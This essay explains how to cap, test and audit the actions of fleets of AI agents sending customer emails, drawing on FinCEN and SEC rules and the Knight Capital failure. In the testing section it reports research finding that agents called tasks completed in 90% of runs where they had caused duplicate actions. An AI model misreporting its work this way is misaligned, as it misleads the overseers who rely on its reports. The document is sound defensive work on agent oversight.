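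Other tasks have more than one principal. Suppose the company and a payment firm share the blame for an error and send a joint apology to 400 customers. Each principal's count should rise by the full 400. If each count rose by only 200, the company could send 1,600 joint emails a week under a limit of 800. If one contractor runs the agents for both firms, its fleet count should also rise by 400, not 800, because only 400 emails went out.

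FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) covers similar overlaps. If one person deposits $5,000 in a personal account and $6,000 in an employer's account on the same day, the bank, if it knows about both deposits, files one report for $11,000 that names both account holders.

The guidance is more cautious about businesses with the same owner. A bank presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent unless the facts suggest otherwise, for instance if they share staff and an address or repeatedly pay each other's expenses. If the bank decides that they aren't independent, it adds their transactions together from then on.

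A contractor running agents for two sister companies could likewise keep their budgets separate by default and combine them if the companies write to the same customers about the same accounts. FinCEN offers no universal test, so a person has to decide and record the reasons.

### Aggregate limits in stock trading

Stock trading offers a closer precedent for a limit that blocks actions. A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself. The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker-dealer with direct access to an exchange to reject orders that would exceed preset financial limits. The limits must apply "in the aggregate for each customer and the broker or dealer". The broker-dealer therefore needs one total for each customer and another for itself, much like a limit on each principal and a limit on the fleet.

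In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, gives the example of a customer with a total limit of $1,000,000 and access to five exchanges. The broker-dealer may set a separate limit of $200,000 at each exchange, but it may not raise one limit to make up for what the customer leaves unused at another. These limits keep the customer within the total without any communication between the exchanges. However, a customer who trades on only one exchange can use only a fifth of the total, as with the fixed shares for separate mail gateways.

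The SEC also requires firms to count orders when they enter the market, before anyone knows whether they will lead to a trade. This resembles reserving emails before sending them. Because some trading strategies complete only a small share of their orders, a firm may count unfilled orders at a discount if a reasonable model supports it and the firm keeps checking the model's accuracy. But if the model predicts that a tenth of orders will go through, a customer with a $1,000,000 limit could enter orders for $10,000,000, and all of them might go through on an unusual day. An email gateway has no reason to apply such a discount, because nearly every email it accepts goes out.

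Some brokerage firms still rely on several stand-alone control systems without considering a customer's activity across all of them. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists this as a common failing in its *Market Access Rule*. SEC staff had already warned in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that firms must coordinate such systems.

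#### Knight Capital in 2012

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker-dealer that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its orders for 45 minutes. It eventually lost more than $460 million, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces to a counter that no longer worked.

Knight's routing software divided customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders for the market. An old function in that software counted the shares bought or sold by the child orders and stopped when they filled the parent order. Knight stopped using the function in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the code and didn't test whether the function still worked.

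In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of its eight routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran the old function, which sent child orders without counting the shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

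The server was processing only 212 parent orders, but they led to 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short.

A firm-wide limit that automatically blocked orders might have contained the damage, but Knight had none. The unmatched trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any control that could stop the router. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

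Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's failure involved no AI agent, but the billing job has the same structure, with a parent budget and many small actions that should count against it. If a software update disconnects the emails from the case budget, the gateway will let every one through. A company-wide count helps only if it doesn't depend on the same code. The SEC also mentions that Knight lacked a simple check comparing the orders leaving its router with those that entered it. A company could similarly compare the number of emails its provider has sent with the number people approved.

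### When copies of one model make the same mistake

A fleet can also do harm when every counter works and every task stays within its budget. Agents that run on the same model with the same instructions may misread a document in the same way. For example, if a new invoice format leads them to mistake a deposit for an overcharge, each agent will apologise to customers who were never overcharged.

Some invented figures show why this matters for the total. Let 100 tasks each have a 1% chance of making a mistake that sends 400 wrong emails. On average, that gives 100 × 0.01 × 400 = 400 wrong emails, whether or not the mistakes are connected, but the bad days look very different:

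| How mistakes occur | Chance that five or more tasks fail | Wrong emails if every task fails | Chance that every task fails |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Independently | About 0.3% | 40,000 | Practically zero |
| All together or not at all | 1% | 40,000 | 1% |

Real fleets will fall somewhere between these rows, depending on how much the tasks have in common. A budget of 500 emails per task doesn't help in either row, because each faulty task sends only 400. A fleet limit helps in both, and helps most when the mistakes are connected.

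The limit also has to be fairly close to normal use. If the contractor's agents usually send 6,000 emails a week and the fleet limit is 10,000, a shared mistake can add 4,000 wrong emails before the limit stops them. A second limit on one kind of email can stop the mistake much sooner. If the whole fleet normally sends 50 apologies a day, a limit of 300 would stop the false ones after 300 at most. A client that had to apologise for a real billing error might then need someone to raise the limit, which seems acceptable because such errors should be rare.

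Counting actions separately for each version of the model or its instructions also helps. The contractor could limit all tasks on a new version to a combined 500 emails on the first day. A fault in that version would then reach at most 500 people, and tasks on the old version could continue.

### What the receiving service can count

The service that receives the actions may have the most complete total. For example, a mail provider handles every email sent through it, including any that bypassed the company's gateway. Its total is more useful if the provider can identify who is responsible for each request.

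This can work well inside one company. *Uber's Rate Limiting System* (Jiang, Gutal and Sheth, 2026) describes a system that limits how many requests one program can send to another. It adds up the requests from all running copies of the calling program, so starting more copies doesn't raise the limit. When the total is too high, all the copies discard a share of their requests, as in the global random drop method described earlier. The system handles around 80 million requests a second.

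Uber's system depends on knowing the name of every caller in its own network. It takes two to three seconds to react, and it lets traffic through if the central controls fail. The delay and the response to failure are acceptable for preventing overload, but an email limit that worked this way could let a burst of emails through before it took effect.

An outside service can usually tell users apart only by their accounts. If the three employees use separate accounts with a mail provider, the provider sees three customers sending up to 2,000 emails each and may have no reason to connect them. If a contractor sends email for 40 companies through one account, the provider sees a single heavy user, and blocking that account would stop email for all 40 companies.

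Brokers face the same difficulty when their customers are other brokers. SEC staff say the firm with market access should set its limit for the broker it deals with, not for that broker's own customers. The firm may also seek assurances that the broker limits each of those customers. A mail provider could likewise set one limit for the contractor and require the contractor to keep a separate limit for each company.

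The contractor could instead send a signed label naming the company behind each email. The provider could then count by company, but it would have to trust whoever signs the labels, and the contractor would have to reveal its clients. Counting by recipient requires neither that trust nor that disclosure. A provider can notice that one address has received twelve nearly identical apologies, regardless of which accounts sent them, as long as all the emails pass through its systems.

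### When one busy user blocks the rest

The main argument for narrow limits is that a broad limit also stops unrelated work. If a marketing job sends 780 emails on Monday, the company has 20 left for the week. When it discovers the billing error on Tuesday, 430 of the 450 customers have to wait.

Moving the busy user to a different group may not help in time. In Snowflake's shared budgets, a change to a user's tag can take up to eight hours to affect the budget, and an administrator has to tag each user individually.

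The company could raise the weekly limit, but at 6,000 it would no longer stop the twelve copies. It can instead guarantee each team a minimum, as with the workers in one job. If four teams are guaranteed 100 emails each, the remaining 400 are open to all. The busiest team can send at most 500, and the other three always have 300 between them. That still isn't enough for a sudden job of 450, so someone also needs the authority to raise the limit for a particular case. FINRA recommends that firms document and approve such increases and restore the original limit afterwards.

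Before enforcing a broad limit, the company can find out whom it would block. Uber lets its teams run a limit in "shadow mode", which records the requests it would have refused but lets them through. A few weeks in this mode would show whether 800 emails is realistic. Uber also recalculates many limits automatically from past peaks, plus a margin. That suits ordinary traffic, but if agents sent duplicate apology emails one week, the email limit could rise the following week.

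Limits can also depend on past experience. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports a US example. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department might raise the thresholds for bank reports and consider how long a bank has known a customer, to reduce the burden on community banks. A company could similarly set a higher limit for a delivery-notice agent that has run for a year without complaints. It should remove the increase when the agent moves to a new model, because the good record came from the old one.

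The limits can also differ in what happens when an agent reaches them. FINRA describes "soft blocks", which hold an order until an employee has reviewed it and recorded a reason for releasing it. The company could use these for its weekly total, so that an urgent email waits for review instead of failing, and keep firm refusals for the case budget and the count for each customer. Soft blocks work only while someone is available to review the queue, so an agent that runs overnight may have to wait until the office opens.

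## Testing the limit and tracing an overrun

Whoever decides whether to accept a system can test its limit before it emails any customers. The tests need a copy of the billing system, a budget of 20 emails and a mail server that delivers only to the company's test mailboxes.

The tester should replace the language models with simple scripts that each keep trying to send until the gateway refuses. A model might stop by itself, which would show that it behaved well but not that the limit works. In Heng's experiment with a limit of 20 commands, showing the team its running count cut the median from 70 commands to 29 without any enforcement. When software enforced the limit, it refused between 1 and 32 further attempts in each run. If a test log contains no refusals, the tester should repeat the test with more demand.

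### Seven tests with harmless emails

| Test | Set-up | Result that passes | Fault that a failure reveals |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Double the sub-agents | 5 workers each try to send 10 emails, then 10 workers do the same in a new run | 20 emails arrive each time | Each worker or process has its own count |
| Start many at the last unit | After 19 emails, 12 workers each request one at the same moment | 1 more arrives | Two workers can pass the check before either uses the allowance |
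| Restart a worker | A worker crashes after 8 emails, and its replacement tries to send 20 | 12 more arrive | A replacement gets a fresh allowance |
| Deliver a request twice | The network repeats a request for one email, with the same reference number | 1 arrives, and the count rises by 1 | The gateway doesn't recognise repeats |
| Delay a confirmation | A worker requests the last 5 emails, which arrive only after the timeout, and another worker then requests 5 | 5 arrive, and the gateway refuses the second worker | A timeout returns allowance that may already be in use |
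| Omit the lineage identifier | One request has no label, and another has an invented task number | Neither email arrives | An agent can send outside its job's budget |
| Rejoin two branches | Two workers pass a reviewer the same allowance of 10, and the reviewer tries to send 20 | 10 arrive | The software adds up copies of one allowance |

The tester should count the emails in the mailboxes rather than rely on the agents' reports. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on simulated services that sometimes lost, delayed or repeated requests. In 90% of the runs where an agent had caused a duplicate, it reported the task as completed. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) guarded against this kind of error by scoring recovery software against a record of real effects that was hidden from the software.

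The system's own count can also measure the wrong thing. In an earlier round of Heng's experiment, a guard made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger, while the task's limit applied to shell commands. Teams ran 22 to 67 commands against a limit of 20.

#### Making the tests hard enough

The test doubles the number of workers because some systems pass by luck with fewer. If each worker has a cap of 4 emails, five workers send exactly 20 and the overall limit of 20 seems to hold, but ten workers send 40. The workers should also run in separate processes, because no earlier test had caught the two-process bug that Microsoft found in TokenOps.

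For the last-unit test, the tester should add a delay of a few seconds to the mail tool and repeat the test many times, because the race condition may not appear when the tool is fast. It may also not appear when the budget is generous, as happened with Khan's unlocked counter.

A restart test should crash the worker at several moments, including just after it reserves an email and just after it sends one. Zhu and Wang check the records after every saved change, not only after the system has recovered. The replacement worker should also have a new session and a new name. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes the right behaviour in a system called CapLease. When software repeats a request that a user has already confirmed, CapLease returns the existing record, and changing the session or the program that carries out the action creates no new budget.

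If repeating the request results in two emails and the count rises by 2, the budget is correct, but a customer would get a duplicate. If two emails arrive and the count rises by only 1, the budget is wrong as well.

In the delayed-confirmation test, the email itself needs to arrive late, because if only the reply is held back, a worker can find the email in the sent folder and stop. Li found that the strongest models, when told to act exactly once, duplicated only 0.5% of actions whose confirmation got lost. When the original request was still on its way, they found no sign of it, tried again and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the figure was 74%. Across the faults Li tested, giving every action a reference number that the service recognised cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

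The rejoining test needs a second test in which the two workers hold separate allowances of 10, and the reviewer should then be able to send 20. Without this second test, software that rejects every merger would pass. Zhu and Wang ran the same check on their model to confirm that a legitimate merger was possible.

Testers can write the faults themselves or use a tool. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes one that inserts faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and records matching traces of normal and disturbed runs. Users have to compare the two traces themselves.

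The results apply to one combination of software and mail service. Marla and Bhatnagar tested every combination of 14 event sequences, three kinds of provider and four recovery policies on LangGraph and Temporal, two platforms for long-running agents. Each of the 168 combinations had the same outcome on both platforms. Li likewise found that the service's handling of reference numbers mattered a great deal and the software around the model mattered little. A company that changes its mail provider should therefore repeat the tests, even if its agents stay the same.

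### Breaking the system to check the tests

Passing every test could mean that the limit works or that the tests can't detect its faults. To tell these apart, the company can ask the supplier for a test copy with one protection switched off. For example, if the copy returns allowance after a timeout, the delayed-confirmation test should fail. If it still passes, the test is too weak to count as evidence. Each copy should have only one protection switched off, or a failure won't show which missing protection caused it.

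In Zhu and Wang's models, the version with this fault broke its rules within three to five steps, so a tester doesn't need a large job to find the fault. In the prototype, three checks detected it, all involving the gateway's record of what it had accepted or done. Checking that the ledger's entries add up to the budget wouldn't detect the fault, because a wrongly returned email only moves from "quarantined" to "available", and the sum stays the same.

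Zhu and Wang also list four faults that can each break a limit of a single action, even when everything else works:

- two branches reserve the same unit
- one reservation produces two emails
- the receipt for a sent email shows a charge of zero
- the gateway accepts an old request after another worker has received its allowance

The seven tests don't cover the false receipt. The tester can add a test for it by having the test server deliver an email and report that it sent none. No gateway can detect this from the receipt alone, so the test passes if a later comparison with the mailbox finds the unreported email.

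For emails and payments, a buyer has good reason to reject a system that fails any of the first six tests in the table. The rejoining test matters only if branches can combine their allowances. For a token budget, a buyer could accept a small overshoot in the last-unit test if the supplier can state the maximum overshoot.

### Comparing the ledger with the mail server

Once the system is running, the company should check regularly that every email in the budget appears under exactly one heading in the ledger. Database testers use a similar check. One such test, documented on cljdoc, simulates transfers between bank accounts and checks that no balance is negative and that the balances always add up to a fixed total.

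The company also has to compare the ledger with the mail server's count, because an email that bypassed the gateway leaves the ledger perfectly balanced. The two needn't be equal while some outcomes are uncertain. If the ledger shows *C* emails committed, *Q* quarantined and *F* forfeited, the number *M* that the server has sent for the job should satisfy

*C* ≤ *M* ≤ *C* + *Q* + *F*.

The earlier ledger had 365 committed, 40 quarantined and none forfeited, so the server should show between 365 and 405 emails. A count of 410 means at least five emails went out without a charge. A count of 360 suggests false receipts or a delayed server log.

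The ledger and the service's quota have to count the same thing. AWS's *Managing your Amazon SES sending limits* explains that the quotas for Amazon's email service count recipients, so an email to 10 people counts as 10. A ledger that counted messages would show 1 for the same email.

The counts being compared also have to cover the same period and senders. The figure in AWS's *GetSendQuota* covers everything an account sent in the previous 24 hours, so it may include password resets and leave out the start of a long job. The company can use it to spot a large discrepancy, but to check one job it needs the server's log, with the gateway's reference number on each email. Matching the entries one by one also finds errors that cancel out in the totals, such as five sent emails missing from the ledger and five ledger entries for emails nobody sent.

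Refunds need the same comparison against the bank's statement, and record changes against the database's log. For model costs, the company has to choose the right figure from the agent software. Anthropic's *cost tracking* warns that one usage field in Claude Code's results undercounts once an agent starts sub-agents, and it names another that covers the whole tree of agents. Comparing the wrong field with the bill would show a gap even if the limit had worked.

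### When the budget runs out halfway

Suppose the billing job has sent 480 emails and four workers have reserved 5 each. The other eight workers still have customers to write to, but no emails are left to reserve.

Stopping every worker at once is the quickest response, but some of the 20 reserved emails may already have gone out, and someone has to find out which. It can also interrupt the job between two related actions, such as a refund and the email announcing it. Letting the four workers finish keeps the job within budget, at exactly 500 emails, because the ledger already counts theirs. Asking a person whether to raise the limit may let the remaining work continue, but an overnight job might have to wait until morning for an answer.

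Existing products respond differently when a run reaches its limit. Docker ends the run for good. Anthropic's session budgets pause the session and keep its history and files. The paused session still accepts answers to approval requests and results from tools that were already running, but it rejects any message that would start new work. Work resumes when someone removes the limit or raises it above the amount already spent. Microsoft's TokenOps refuses all further calls in a run until an operator resumes it.

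For the billing job, the gateway should refuse new reservations, let the reserved emails go out, and then pause and ask a person whether to continue. That person needs a list of the customers who haven't had an email, since "the budget is used up" doesn't show whether 5 or 300 are waiting. If the emails might be wrong, the company should stop everything immediately, including the reserved emails, because those are probably wrong too.

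A job can also reserve part of its budget for its last stage. In Heng's experiment, one arrangement gave 14 of the 20 commands to the agent doing the work and reserved 6 for the agent checking it. All five runs stayed within budget, and the teams' average progress score was 0.960, compared with 0.874 when they shared one enforced count. Another setting differed between the two arrangements, so the split may not explain the difference in scores.

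#### What to record when a run stops

When a budget ends a run, Docker shows the user a message and issues an event that other software can read. In evaluation runs, it also saves a termination record. The fields would suit an email budget with few changes:

| Field | Docker's example | Billing job |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Reason | Budget exceeded | Budget reached |
| Which budget | The run | Billing-17 |
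| Which limit | Maximum cost | Emails |
| Used | $0.0312 | 500 |
| Maximum | $0.0300 | 500 |
| Setting to change | `budget.max_cost` | The email limit for Billing-17 |

Docker also gives a stopped run a different end reason from a completed one. This is useful because the termination record doesn't change the evaluation's verdict, so the verdict alone doesn't show whether a run was cut off. Docker's example includes a run that was cut off and still passed.

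The record doesn't show which agents used the budget. Docker puts that breakdown in a separate usage event, so the company has to save both the record and the event. For the billing job, the log should also include each worker's share, any emails still reserved or quarantined, and the request that the gateway refused.

### Tracing one overrun

Suppose an earlier version of the gateway enforced each worker's share but didn't check that the shares added up to 500 or less. The orchestrator estimated that worker 4's region had 150 affected customers and allotted that worker 150 emails. The other eleven workers got 35 each, so the shares totalled 150 + (11 × 35) = 535.

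Worker 4's region turned out to have 75 affected customers. When the confirmation for its batch was late, worker 4 sent the whole batch again under a new reference number, using all 150 emails. The other workers had 375 customers between them and emailed each one once. Worker 9 started last, when the job had sent 490 emails, and emailed its 35 customers, bringing the total to 525.

The investigation can start with the mail server, which also recorded 525 emails, so the gateway counted correctly and no email bypassed it. The log shows that worker 9 sent the 501st email and every one after it. But no worker exceeded its share. The shares add up to more than 500, and nothing checked their total. The list of recipients shows that worker 4 sent two apologies to each of 75 customers.

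If the company attributes the overrun to the last worker to act, worker 9 is responsible for all 25 excess emails, although it did exactly what the company wanted. If worker 9 had started first, the company would have blamed another worker, because this rule shows only when the job passed its limit, not why.

Blaming the worker that used the most of the budget would single out worker 4, which did make a mistake. But the same rule would have blamed worker 4 if its region really had 150 affected customers and each had received one email. It makes sense to check the worker with the highest use first, but high use isn't evidence of a mistake.

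Attributing the overrun to the orchestrator explains how the job could pass 500 while every worker stayed within its share. It doesn't explain the duplicates, which would have annoyed 75 customers even if the total had stayed below the limit.

Research on failures in multi-agent systems makes similar distinctions. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the step where a failure becomes visible from the earliest decisive error, which here is the orchestrator's division of the budget. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes the failure to a later check if that check should have caught the error but didn't, so the software that should have added up the shares would be at fault. The instructions in *VerifyMAS* (2026) exclude agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, so worker 9 is not at fault.

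Responsibility can also be shared. Worker 4's mistake and the orchestrator's were both necessary for the overrun:

| Worker 4 repeats its batch | Shares total | Emails sent | Overshoot |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No | 500 | 450 | 0 |
| No | 535 | 450 | 0 |
| Yes | 500 | 490 | 0 |
| Yes | 535 | 525 | 25 |

The rows with a total of 500 assume that worker 4's share was 115. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) divides credit among agents by the Shapley value, which averages what each one adds over every combination of the others. Applied to these two mistakes, it assigns 12.5 excess emails to each, because either one adds 25 if the other has already happened and nothing if it hasn't. Using this method requires knowing what would have happened in every combination, of which there are four for two mistakes and 2¹³ = 8,192 for 13 agents.

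All 525 emails count against the billing job and the company's weekly limit, whichever agent was at fault. Deducting 25 emails from worker 9's next allowance would only leave more customers without an apology. Finding the cause helps the company decide what to repair. Here, it should make the gateway check the shares and stop workers from repeating a batch under a new reference number.

A job-wide count would have stopped the 501st email, but 25 of worker 9's customers would have received no apology and 75 of worker 4's would have received two. The company should therefore add two acceptance tests, one with shares that total 535, which the software must refuse, and one with a worker that repeats a batch under a new number.
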